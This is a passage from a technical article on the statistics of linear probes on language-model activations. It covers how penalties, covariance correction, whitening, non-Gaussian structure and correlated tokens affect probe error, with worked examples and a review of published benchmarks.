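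These figures describe variation across all kinds of tokens, whereas a probe's error depends on the within-class covariance of the vectors it receives. There is indirect evidence that this covariance is uneven too. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would obey its system prompt or a conflicting user request. Correcting the mean difference for the within-class covariance made it almost perpendicular to its original direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.022 across layers. Poorly estimated variances could also turn a probe that far, but they would ruin its accuracy, and here the best balanced accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.97.

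### The mean difference and Fisher's discriminant

Let σ_j² be the within-class variance along the j-th principal component, and μ_j the component of μ in that direction. The oracle's error is now Q(s) with

$$s^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_j^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

which reduces to the earlier definition of s when all the variances are equal. A shift between the classes is worth more in a direction where activations vary little.

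Dobriban and Wager derive the error of both extremes of regularised discriminant analysis for a general spectrum in their Theorem 3.5. They assume balanced classes and a mean difference spread evenly over all directions. In the notation used here, the mean-difference probe has

$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2\,\overline{\sigma^2}+(d/n)\,\overline{\sigma^4}}}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the d directions. Fisher's discriminant, which needs more labels than dimensions, has

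$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\sqrt{1-\frac dn}\;\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}}\right).$$

Fisher's formula depends on the spectrum only through s, but the mean-difference formula contains the average of σ⁴, which a few large variances can dominate. The noise in the mean difference along direction j has variance σ_j²/n, and new activations vary by σ_j² along it, so the direction adds σ_j⁴/n to the variance of the score. A direction with 100 times the variance therefore adds 10,000 times as much. If the variances follow a power law with α = 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average of σ⁴ is 85 times what it would be if the same total variance were spread equally. The mean-difference probe then needs 85 times as many labels to keep this noise term the same size.

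### A worked example

In one example, there are 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 labels, and ‖μ‖² = 4 is spread evenly across the directions. Of these directions, 41 (about 1%) have variance 50 and the rest have variance 0.505, so the average variance is 1. If every direction had variance 1, the mean-difference probe would have 7.9% error.

With the uneven spectrum, the average of σ⁴ is 25.25 and the formula gives

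$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4+4\times 25.25}}\right)=Q(0.39)=34.8\%.$$

The 41 large directions account for 102 of the 105 units under the square root, but for only 1% of the squared mean difference. If these directions were known and removed, the squared mean difference would fall only from 4 to 3.96, while the sum under the root would fall from 105 to 3.01. The error would be Q(2.28), or 1.1%.

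Adding labels is much less effective than making this correction. The mean-difference probe needs about 18,000 labels to reach 10% error. Even with unlimited labels, its error is 2.3%, nine times the oracle's 0.26%, because it still weights the noisy directions too heavily. With 8,192 labels, Fisher's discriminant has 2.7% error, compared with 16% for the mean-difference probe.

The example is deliberately extreme. Dobriban and Wager work out which spectrum is worst for the mean-difference probe when the variances average 1 and all lie between two given bounds. In that spectrum every variance equals one of the bounds, so for bounds of 0.505 and 50 it is the spectrum in this example. For Fisher's discriminant, the worst spectrum is the one with all variances equal.

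The error depends on more than the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Dobriban and Wager compared two spectra with similar ratios and the same oracle error of 1%. One came from a model of family trees in population genetics, and the other had variances spaced like the quantiles of an exponential distribution. Regularised discriminant analysis did far worse on the exponential spectrum, in both theory and simulations.

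### When the signal lies in the large directions

If the whole mean difference lies in the 41 large directions instead, and ‖μ‖² is still 4, s² drops to 0.08 and even the oracle has 39% error. For a fair comparison, the oracle error must return to 0.26%, which requires lengthening μ until ‖μ‖² = 392.

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, drop the assumption that the mean difference is evenly spread. For any μ, their formula for the mean-difference probe is

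$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2\sigma_j^2+\frac1n\sum_j\sigma_j^4}}\right).$$

The second sum still contributes 101, but the first is now about 19,600, and the error is 0.26%, almost the same as the oracle's. Removing the large directions would now remove the signal and raise the error to 50%.

Milder correlations have the same effect on a smaller scale. One of Wang and Jiang's simulations has 100 dimensions and 200 examples, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring coordinates and an oracle error of 10%. Under their formula, the mean-difference probe has about 11% error when μ lies along the component with the largest variance, and 29% when μ lies along the component with the smallest.

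So the mean difference can be nearly perfect or nearly useless under the same covariance, depending on where the concept lies in the spectrum. We can estimate the spectrum from the activations of unlabelled text, but we need labels to locate the concept within it.

### What a finite penalty does

Regularised discriminant analysis, which classifies exactly as the ridge classifier does, lies between the two extremes. Theorem 3.1 of Dobriban and Wager gives its error for any λ and any spectrum. The theorem uses functions from random matrix theory, but these can be rearranged into a more readable form with a single unknown, an effective penalty κ that solves

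$$\kappa=\lambda+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\kappa}.$$

On average, the classifier behaves as if it knew the true variances and divided the j-th component of the mean difference by σ_j² + κ. The error is

$$Q\!\left(\sqrt{1-f}\;\frac{\sum_j \mu_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\kappa)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\kappa)^2+f}}\right),\qquad f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_j^4}{(\sigma_j^2+\kappa)^2}.$$

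The factor √(1 − f) accounts for the loss from estimating the covariance. When the variances are equal, it is the covariance factor K from the section on ridge classifiers.

Dividing by σ_j² + κ damps a direction only if its variance is well above κ. In the example, λ = 1 gives κ = 2.8, so the classifier divides the large directions by 52.8 and the others by 3.3. Relative to the others, the large directions therefore get one-sixteenth of the weight they have in the mean difference. At λ = 100, κ is 103 and the two divisors are 153 and 104, so the large directions keep about two-thirds of that relative weight.

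| Method | Signal spread evenly | Signal in the 41 large directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ → 0 | 2.9% | 0.94% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.83% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.3% | 0.48% |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 7.5% | 0.30% |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | 28.6% | 0.27% |
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | 34.8% | 0.26% |
| Covariance known exactly | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Large directions removed | 1.1% | 50% |

When the signal is spread evenly, the best λ is about 1. A smaller λ damps the large directions more but increases the error from estimating the covariance. When the signal lies in the large directions, damping them only makes the probe worse, so the best λ is infinite.

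A weak penalty is safer if the location of the signal is unknown. Performance is at most 0.7 percentage points worse in either column with λ → 0, but can be more than 30 points worse with an infinite λ. This holds at 0.25 labels per dimension, but the error of a ridge classifier with almost no penalty still peaks near one label per dimension.

The best λ also depends on signal strength. Corollary 3.4 of Dobriban and Wager implies that it approaches a finite limit, determined by the spectrum and n/d, as the signal grows. In the example with the evenly spread signal, the best λ rises from about 1 to about 6. With a strong signal, the noise in the class averages matters less, so there is less reason to damp the large directions. In ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, the best penalty falls to zero as the signal grows.

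A ridge penalty makes the most sense if the optimal weights, μ_j/σ_j², are equally likely to point in any direction. If the covariance is also known, the best estimate of the weights divides the mean difference by σ_j² plus a constant. This assumption implies that most of the mean difference lies in the large-variance directions, because the size of μ_j is then proportional to σ_j² on average. If μ itself is equally likely to point in any direction, the large-variance directions should be damped much more heavily than any ridge penalty damps them. This is why removing them works better than every λ in the first column of the table.

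The penalty affects logistic probes in a similar way. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the penalised logistic objective in whitened coordinates, where every principal component is rescaled to have variance 1. The penalty ‖w‖² then becomes a sum of squared weights, each divided by the variance of its component. This penalises weights on small-variance components more heavily, so a stronger penalty pushes the probe further towards large-variance components.

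### Why the best penalty can be zero or negative

With fewer labels than dimensions, κ stays positive even when λ is zero. The many small-variance directions together act as a penalty because the classifier can use them to fit what the large-variance directions don't explain. In the example, κ is 1.58 at λ = 0, and adding an explicit penalty raises it further. If κ is already too large at λ = 0, any positive λ makes the probe worse.

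This happens in the example when labels are scarcer. With 256 labels, κ is 8.8 at λ = 0, but the best value is about 4.1. Reaching that value requires a negative penalty, λ ≈ −3.6, which gives an error of 13.9%, compared with 18.2% at λ = 0 and 19.6% at λ = 1. The ridge formula still works with a negative λ as long as the matrix XXᵀ + nλI has only positive eigenvalues on the centred data, as it does here. If the large directions are known, removing them is a better option in practice, with an error of 5.4%.

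Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits its training labels exactly and still has close to the lowest possible error. Wang and Thrampoulidis study it for two kinds of spectrum. In a balanced spectrum, the largest variance is less than roughly 1/n of the total. In a bi-level spectrum, one variance exceeds that level and each of the others is small compared with the sum of the variances below it. Wang and Thrampoulidis identify regimes where the minimum-norm interpolator beats classifiers with a positive penalty.

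Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, allow several large variances. They bound the error for each λ, and the bound decreases as λ approaches zero if a few variances are much larger than the rest. The proof requires that at most a fifth of ‖μ‖² lies in the high-variance directions. Their Example 1 violates this condition by placing μ along the direction of largest variance, so their simulations are better evidence than the bound.

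In one simulation with 500 dimensions and 30 training examples, three dimensions had variance 1 and the rest had variance 0.01. The signal pointed in a random direction. The interpolator did best, followed by λ = 0.5, λ = 3 and the mean difference. The formula for κ explains this order. Relative to the mean difference, the interpolator damps the three large directions about 6.5 times as much as the others, while λ = 0.5 damps them 2.4 times as much and λ = 3 only 1.3 times. When Minsker and colleagues replaced this spectrum with variances falling evenly from 1 to almost 0, all four classifiers performed about equally well.

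Language-model activations probably fit neither of Wang and Thrampoulidis's categories. If 30 components hold at least 40% of the variance, the largest holds more than 1.3%, so the spectrum is not balanced for a probe with 100 labels. Several components are probably this large, not just one. This is closer to Minsker and colleagues' setting, where a weak penalty does well if the concept lies mostly outside the high-variance directions.

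### Standardising and removing components

Standardising needs few examples because it estimates only one number per coordinate, the standard deviation. With 64 examples, the estimate is typically within about 9% of the true value. But standardising works only if the large-variance directions coincide with coordinates. If the 41 large-variance directions in the example were coordinates, standardising would make all the variances equal and the mean difference would have 1.1% error. If they were random directions instead, every coordinate would already have a variance near 1, so standardising would change almost nothing and the error would stay at 35%.

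Standardising controls massive activations well because they occupy only a handful of coordinates. It does less for large components that involve many coordinates, and it can do harm by amplifying coordinates with little variance and no information. Holstege and colleagues tested standardising on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about ten percentage points lower than with no preprocessing.

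Removing the top principal components works for any orientation, but it requires estimating them first. Estimates from the 1,024 labelled examples alone capture about 96% of each large direction. The remaining 4% of a variance of 50 is still four times the variance of an ordinary direction, and by a rough calculation the probe's error is about 1.5% instead of 1.1%.

Removing principal components can also remove the concept itself. In a balanced dataset, the gap between the classes adds ‖μ‖² = 4 to the variance along μ, raising it to about 4.5, compared with 0.505 along ordinary directions. After the 41 large directions, the next principal component of the pooled data is therefore mostly the concept, and removing 42 components instead of 41 would delete around 60% of the squared mean difference. Subtracting each class's average from its activations before computing the components avoids this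 mistake, but doesn't help if the concept really lies along a large component.

Delisle and Tan removed only the first component, aiming to improve sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. In models where the component dominated, the most important features became much more reproducible between training runs. But the average accuracy of logistic probes trained on 20 of these features changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is weak evidence about probes on raw activations, since selecting 20 features already excludes most of the unwanted variance.

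### Shrinkage and whitening

Shrinkage estimators choose a penalty from the activations without a validation set. The best-known is the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which replaces the estimated within-class covariance S by a mixture:

$$(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,\bar v\,I .$$

Here v̄ is the average variance, and the method chooses ρ to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix entries. The result is regularised discriminant analysis with λ = ρv̄/(1 − ρ). *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) used it on standardised activations, averaged over tokens, to separate a model's own summaries from human-written ones.

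The method adapts well to the two spectra considered so far. With equal variances, ρ approaches 1 and λ becomes infinite, which is the best choice. In the uneven example, ρ is about 0.14 and λ is 0.17. This gives 2.6% error when the signal is spread evenly, close to the 2.3% of the best λ. When the signal lies in the large directions, the same λ gives 0.8% error instead of 0.26%, because the estimate of λ depends only on the covariance, not on where the signal lies. The method also minimises squared error in the matrix entries rather than classification error. That squared error depends mostly on the largest variances, whereas a probe can depend heavily on the small ones.

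Whitening goes further and is meant to make all the variances equal. Holstege and colleagues recommend it for probes that might otherwise rely on a misleading but prominent feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. On that dataset, it improved accuracy on the worst combination of bird type and background by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task where the misleading feature is the presence of a negation word. They suggest that this may be because negation is not a large-variance feature or is needed for the task.

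With fewer labels than dimensions, whitening by the plain sample covariance of the labelled examples does not produce a new probe. The proof of Holstege and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, for balanced classes, the maximum-margin classifier on the whitened data is the minimum-norm interpolator of the original data. Ridge already gives this probe as λ → 0, with 2.9% error in the example. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a more refined shrinkage estimator, also by Ledoit and Wolf, that keeps the estimated principal components but adjusts each variance separately.

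Even exact whitening can fail if many directions have almost no variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained a small network to represent a point in a square. Two components accounted for 99.57% of the variance, and the variances of the others were several orders of magnitude smaller. Whitening would amplify those other directions until they varied as much as the two that matter, and a mean-difference probe with few labels would pick up noise from all of them. The table shows a milder version. When the signal lies in the high-variance directions, whitening with the exact covariance gives 1.1% error, four times that of the plain mean difference.

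### Estimating the covariance from unlabelled activations

Labels are necessary for estimating the class averages, but not for estimating how activations vary. If a large unlabelled sample made the within-class covariance practically known, the probe could divide each component of the mean difference by its true variance. Wang and Jiang's Theorem 2.1 covers this case. For balanced classes, the error is the familiar

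$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}}\right),$$

with s now defined for the general spectrum. For the example with the signal spread evenly, the benefit is large at every number of labels:

| Labels | Mean difference | Covariance known |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 46.0% | 17.7% |
| 256 | 42.2% | 5.4% |
| 1,024 | 34.8% | 1.1% |

The unlabelled sample has to be several times larger than d. Estimating the covariance from N separate examples multiplies the quantity inside Q by √(1 − d/N). With 20,480 unlabelled activations, the probe trained on 1,024 labels would have 2.1% error instead of 1.1%.

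A less obvious problem is that unlabelled activations come from both classes, so their covariance also includes the gap between the classes. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that after whitening by this overall covariance, the squared-loss probe and the mean difference have the same direction. The result concerns the whole population, in effect unlimited labels. With few labels, dividing by the overall covariance shrinks the true signal in the mean difference by a factor of 1 + s², because the concept itself creates extra variance along that direction. The noise in the other directions does not shrink. If half the unlabelled examples are positive, the error becomes

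$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+(1+s^2)^2\,d/n}}\right),$$

which is 33% with 1,024 labels, almost as bad as no correction at all.

The damage is much smaller when the concept is rare. If a fraction q of the unlabelled examples is positive, the factor 1 + s² becomes 1 + 4q(1 − q)s². At q = 1%, the error is 2.0%. A company monitoring for a rare kind of misuse could therefore estimate the covariance from ordinary traffic, or from known negatives, if positives vary around their own mean roughly as negatives do.

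The unlabelled activations should come from the kind of text on which the probe will run, because the variance of the probe's score in use depends on that text. A small curated training set may lack some of the directions in which those activations vary most, and no penalty tuned on the training set can damp variation that is absent from it. It can be less serious when the training set contains variation that the test data lack. Minsker and colleagues added very large noise to 15 of 500 coordinates in a training set of 30 examples but left the test data clean. The mean-difference probe failed, but the interpolator still classified well because it had damped those coordinates.

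## Activations that are not Gaussian and examples that are not independent

The formulas so far assume Gaussian clusters and independent examples. Language-model activations are not exactly Gaussian, but this often matters little when labels are scarce. Dependence between examples matters more. Probing datasets often contain many tokens from one prompt or many rewordings of one sentence, which can make thousands of examples equivalent to a few hundred independent ones.

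### Why means and covariances are often enough

A linear probe's output depends on an activation only through its score, a sum of d terms w_j x_j. If no small group of terms dominates and the coordinates are not too strongly dependent, the central limit theorem makes this sum roughly Gaussian within each class, whatever the distribution of the individual coordinates. The error then depends only on the mean and variance of the score, and therefore only on the class means and covariances, a property called Gaussian universality.

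The central limit theorem applies to a fixed w, but training picks w after seeing the data and could pick an unusual direction. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, prove universality for mixtures under these conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from a fixed number of clusters, and n and d grow in proportion.
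- The loss is never negative and changes at a bounded rate, and the penalty has no jumps.
- The weights stay within a bounded set, the scores they produce have no heavy tails, and the cluster means and covariances are bounded.
- The label depends smoothly on a few linear projections of the activation and on random noise, and can depend in any way on the cluster.
- Within each cluster, the score becomes Gaussian as d grows, for every w in the bounded set.

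The minimum of the training objective then approaches the value it would have for Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances. Under two further technical conditions, the test error also approaches its value for those clusters. The proof gradually replaces the real data with Gaussian data and shows that the objective hardly changes.

The result depends mostly on the condition on the score. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, point out that nobody can verify this condition from the data distribution alone. Dandi and colleagues prove that it holds for Gaussian clusters passed through one layer of random weights and a smooth nonlinearity, provided no single probe weight is too large. A transformer has many layers of trained weights, so this proof does not cover its activations.

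### Tests on images

Loureiro and colleagues tested the Gaussian formulas on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each a set of 70,000 images with 784 pixels per image. The MNIST task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and the Fashion-MNIST task was to tell clothes from accessories. They trained logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty, equivalent to λ = 0.05 for MNIST and λ = 1 for Fashion-MNIST at one label per dimension. They then treated each class as a single Gaussian cluster, estimated its mean and covariance, and put these into the formulas.

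The predicted test error and training loss agreed well with the measured curves on both datasets, though the comparison is by eye. They also agreed when the images first went through a layer of random weights. The best λ was finite on both datasets, but the formulas also give a finite optimum with these covariances, so the finite λ is not a sign of non-Gaussian data.

Dandi and colleagues took images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST, passed them through 1,176 random features, and compared the resulting data with a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters, one per type of item. Ridge and logistic classifiers had almost the same training and test errors on both.

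These results support the formulas for image data, but the formulas require class means and covariances, which 100 labels are too few to estimate. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) also give a counterexample on MNIST in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. Their classifier's scores are clearly not Gaussian, and a Gaussian approximation fails to predict its test performance.

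### Why few labels hide non-Gaussian structure

Yaakoubi and colleagues split the score of a new activation x into two parts:

$$w\cdot x\approx \bar w\cdot x+\alpha z .$$

Here w̄ is the average of w over possible training sets, z is an independent standard normal variable, and α measures how much w varies between training sets. The second part is always Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian only if w̄·x is. The paper's derivation relies on a conjecture about non-Gaussian data. For the mean-difference probe, however, the split follows directly from w = μ + g/√n, in units where σ = 1. The part of the score along μ has variance s², and the rest has variance d/n.

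With s = 2, d = 4,096 and 64 labels, these variances are 4 and 64. About 94% of the total variance therefore comes from errors in w spread over thousands of coordinates, so any unusual structure along μ has little effect on the total.

Mai and Liao study the structure along μ with a linear factor model, in which each activation is a sum of d independent factors, each multiplied by its own fixed vector. A few factors shift with the label, and the rest are pure noise. Mai and Liao prove that the error matches that of the equivalent Gaussian clusters if and only if the noise in the label-carrying factors is Gaussian. The distribution of the other factors doesn't matter, because the probe averages over many of them. The probe gives the label-carrying factors enough weight that their distributions affect the score.

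For example, suppose that the noise along μ is a coin toss between −1 and +1 and all other noise is Gaussian. The mean-difference probe then has these errors at s = 2 and d = 4,096:

| Labels | Gaussian noise along μ | Coin-toss noise along μ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| 1,024 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 4,096 | 3.7% | 1.1% |

The two cases differ noticeably only when d/n is not large compared with s². For a probe trained on a few hundred labels, Gaussian theory is more accurate than one would expect from the shape of the clusters.

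Non-Gaussian factors also change which loss is best. With the square loss, an example's weight in the fit is a linear function of its margin, so the trained classifier depends only on means and covariances and is statistically the same as one trained on Gaussian data that shares them. The logistic loss can adapt to the actual shape of the distribution. In a simulation with 800 examples in 200 dimensions, where one label-carrying factor had coin-toss noise, logistic regression beat the square loss even when the square loss was given its best penalty, but it did not when the noise was Gaussian. The square loss is therefore optimal for Gaussian clusters but not for clusters of other shapes in general. This simulation had four labels per dimension, though, which is far more data than most probes have.

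### Concepts made of several sub-clusters

Coin-toss noise along μ splits each class into two sub-clusters, both shifted along μ. A concept such as "harmful request" may instead have sub-clusters in very different directions, for instance one for cyberattacks and one for poisons.

Suppose 90% of positives belong to sub-cluster A and 10% to sub-cluster B. Each sub-cluster lies 4 noise units from the negatives, in perpendicular directions. The mean-difference probe points mostly towards A because it averages over all positives. With 1,024 balanced labels in 4,096 dimensions, and a threshold that flags 1% of negatives, it detects 63% of A and 2% of B. With unlimited labels, it would detect 95% of A and 3% of B.

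Correcting for the within-class covariance helps here because the gap between A and B adds variance to the positive class, so Fisher's discriminant gives less weight to the direction that separates them. With unlimited labels, it detects 89% of A and 30% of B. This is a reason to prefer a weaker penalty when there are enough labels to estimate the covariance. Weighting the two sub-clusters equally in the positive average would do better still, detecting 69% of each, but it requires knowing which examples belong to B.

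Sub-clusters don't violate Dandi and colleagues' conditions, because the formulas can treat A, B and the negatives as three Gaussian clusters. Describing all positives by one mean and one covariance would be a mistake. Loureiro and colleagues did this with five digits in each class and still predicted the overall error well, but overall error is a poor measure of performance on a small sub-cluster. In the example, B makes up 5% of a balanced test set, so missing all of it adds at most five percentage points to the overall error.

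### Features that fire rarely

A rare feature can make Gaussian theory far too optimistic if it affects many coordinates at once. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) analyses an extreme case. A label of +1 or −1 is copied down a binary tree, and each copy flips with a small probability ε. The classifier has to recover the original label from the leaves alone, which are thousands of +1s and −1s.

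With unlimited data, logistic regression gives every leaf the same weight, so it takes a majority vote. If exactly one of the two top branches flips, half the leaves are under the wrong label and the vote is right only half the time. The error is therefore at least ε. For ε = 0.01, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance predicts an error below one in a million, but the true error is at least 1%.

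Garnier-Brun and colleagues keep the exact distribution of the vote in their theory and treat all other directions as Gaussian. The theory closely matches the measured error of logistic regression on trees with 64 to 16,384 leaves. In activations, sarcasm or role-play might act like a flipped top branch, since it could change how a whole text represents a concept. If one text in 100 has such a feature, the probe may have an error floor that doesn't show up in a covariance matrix.

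Gaussian theory can also overestimate the error when a rare feature occupies a single coordinate. Suppose that one coordinate equals 100 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest, whether or not the concept is present. Its variance is 99. With 64 labels, s = 2 and d = 4,096, the covariance formula predicts that the mean-difference probe's error will rise from 31.4% to 39.4%, but with a well-placed threshold it rises only to about 31.5%. The coordinate is 0 in 99% of new texts, so it contributes nothing to their scores, and about half of all training sets contain no text where it is nonzero.

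Extreme training examples affect the threshold more than the direction, because one or two of them can shift a class average a lot. Standardising each coordinate limits this shift. A coordinate that fires in only one of 64 training examples has a standardised value of about 8 in that example, however large its raw value. When it fires again on a new text, it changes the score by about 1, while the score's standard deviation is about 8.

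The massive activations described earlier can mislead the mean-difference probe only through their variation between examples, because a constant value cancels.

### When some examples are much noisier than others

Extreme values can also affect a whole example. Adomaityte and colleagues model this by giving each example its own noise variance Δ:

$$x=y\,\mu+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z .$$

In their main test of the penalty, each example's variance Δ averages 1 but has a heavy tail. It is below 0.6 for half the examples and above 5 for about one in 57. With the square loss and balanced classes, the best λ was finite and depended on n/d. For Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances, the best λ would be infinite.

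Their equations show why. In a ridge classifier, the weight of a training example in the fit is

$$c=\frac{1-r}{1+\gamma\Delta},$$

where r is the margin the example would have if left out of training, and γ grows as λ shrinks. A finite penalty therefore gives noisy examples less weight. An infinite penalty gives every example the same weight, so the noisiest ones contribute most of the error in w. The ideal weights are proportional to 1/Δ. For this distribution they are worth exactly as much as doubling the number of labels.

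The first three columns of errors below come from solving the equations at d = 4,096 and ‖μ‖ = 2. The last column comes from a separate calculation for a mean-difference probe on activations that have been centred and scaled to length 1.

| Labels | Mean difference (λ → ∞) | Ridge, best λ | Ridge, λ → 0 | Mean difference, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 26.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| 256 | 13.7% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
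| 1,024 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% |

With 64 labels, a ridge classifier with almost no penalty is practically optimal, because in so many dimensions an exact fit weights the examples by about 1/Δ. With 1,024 labels, the best penalty is about λ = 4, and very small or very large penalties do worse. Scaling each activation to unit length gives most of the same benefit without a penalty to tune, because Δ can be estimated almost exactly from the length of a high-dimensional activation.

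The mean-difference errors are all lower than for Gaussian noise with the same covariance, because most examples lie closer to their class mean. Adomaityte and colleagues found the same in simulations, but the error rose when they contaminated Gaussian clusters with noise of infinite variance.

Probes that average over tokens probably receive inputs with unequal noise. An average over 10 tokens varies more than an average over 500, so a dataset that mixes short and long texts has a wide range of Δ. A practitioner can check for this by comparing the norms of the centred activations.

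### Why 5,000 tokens are not 5,000 examples

All of these results assume that the noise in each training example is independent. Tokens from the same prompt break this assumption because they share its topic, style and wording. If every token has its prompt's label, adding tokens from the same prompts mostly repeats the same noise.

Suppose that a fraction ρ of the within-class variance is common to all tokens in a prompt. The average of m tokens then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/m in each direction, in units of the variance of a single token. It would be 1/m if the tokens were independent. The ratio of the two is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective number of labels:

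$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For example, 100 prompts with 50 tokens each give n = 5,000. If ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7 and n_eff is 318. In 4,096 dimensions, the sample ratio falls from 1.22 to 0.078. At s = 2, the mean-difference probe's error on tokens from new prompts is 16.5%, whereas the formula for 5,000 independent examples gives 3.4%. Using more tokens from the same prompts can't raise n_eff above 100/0.3 = 333, but adding 100 new prompts would double n_eff.

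A random split of the tokens into training and test sets would hide the problem. The probe has learned the shared noise of each training prompt, so in this example its error on held-out tokens from those prompts would be below 0.01%. All tokens from a prompt have to go in the same set.

A practitioner can estimate ρ by standardising the activations, subtracting the class averages, and averaging the cosine similarity between tokens from the same prompt. The estimate is approximate because neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones, and a few high-variance directions can dominate the result.

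The effective number replaces n in determining how well the probe estimates the class means, but the error peak of an unpenalised ridge classifier still depends on how many training examples it can fit exactly. Each distinct token adds a constraint even when it is correlated with others, so the peak stays near 4,096 tokens. A dataset can therefore be close to the peak while containing only as much information about the means as 318 independent labels. Scikit-learn's default penalty also depends on the total number of tokens, so λ is 1/5,000 here instead of 1/318.

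Averaging the tokens within each prompt before training doesn't change the mean-difference probe's direction, but it makes the number of independent examples obvious. Averaging at test time as well helps more. In the example, it reduces the error from 16.5% to 4.1%, provided every token carries the concept's full shift.

The same formula applies to paraphrases if all versions of a sentence have the same label. With 40 sentences, 20 versions of each and ρ = 0.8, the 800 examples are equivalent to about 49 independent ones.

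The effect reverses when each template produces both a positive and a negative example. The noise the two share cancels in the mean difference, leaving a fraction 1 − ρ of the usual variance. With 40 such pairs, ρ = 0.8, s = 2 and d = 4,096, the error is about 14%, compared with 30% for 80 independent examples. This assumes that the concept shifts activations in the same way in every template. If the shift varies, estimating the average direction still requires many different templates.

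## What experiments with probes on language models show

In the largest published comparison, tuning the penalty of a logistic probe raised its accuracy by about three percentage points over scikit-learn's default. The gain was about six points on the hardest concepts and almost nothing on easy ones. The mean-difference probe did worst on average, although it is optimal in theory for balanced clusters with equal noise.

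### Tuned, default and infinite penalties

Gao and colleagues ran this comparison on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and on six datasets of human-written text. At every layer, they standardised the last token's activation, trained logistic probes on 64% of the examples and used another 16% to choose λ. They then refitted the probe on both parts and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for five random splits and reported the accuracy at the layer that did best in validation.

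The experiments compared the tuned probe with a logistic probe at C = 1, a mean-difference probe with its threshold at the midpoint, and xRFM, a nonlinear classifier. The table gives each method's best-layer accuracy, averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | Tuned logistic | Logistic, C = 1 | Mean difference | xRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false statements) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
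| STSA (film-review sentiment) | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 92.6% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| CounterFact (true or false statements) | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 76.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 76.0% |
| Common (common claims) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| Average | 86.6% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |

These experiments used more than a few labels. The published accuracies for Common, CounterFact and Sarcasm are all multiples of a sixtieth of a percentage point, as five test sets of 1,200 examples would produce. That implies about 4,800 examples for the final fit. The models' activations have between 2,048 and 8,192 dimensions, so the ratio of examples to dimensions, n/d, runs from about 0.6 to 2.3. In the equal-noise formulas, the choice of penalty matters far more in this range than with 64 labels.

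The loss from the default penalty is roughly what those formulas predict. For logistic regression at s = 2 and n = d, they predict that C = 1 reduces the separation along the probe's direction by about 12%. Converting the accuracies in the table to separations gives a loss of about 4% on Sarcasm, 16% on CounterFact and 29% on Common. The three datasets are the same size, so n/d can't explain these differences. Label noise might explain them, because noisier labels call for a stronger penalty in the teacher–student model, and every method makes the most errors on Common.

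The mean-difference probe's results are harder to reconcile with equal noise. It beat the tuned probe in only 2 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, both on Cities, and the untuned probe in 14, including all six models on Common. Part of its disadvantage may come from preprocessing, because Gao and colleagues standardised the activations for the logistic probes but computed the mean difference on raw activations, where a few large coordinates can dominate. An infinitely strong penalty on the logistic probe would give a mean-difference probe on standardised activations, which they didn't test. The 4-point gap therefore combines the effects of the penalty and of standardising.

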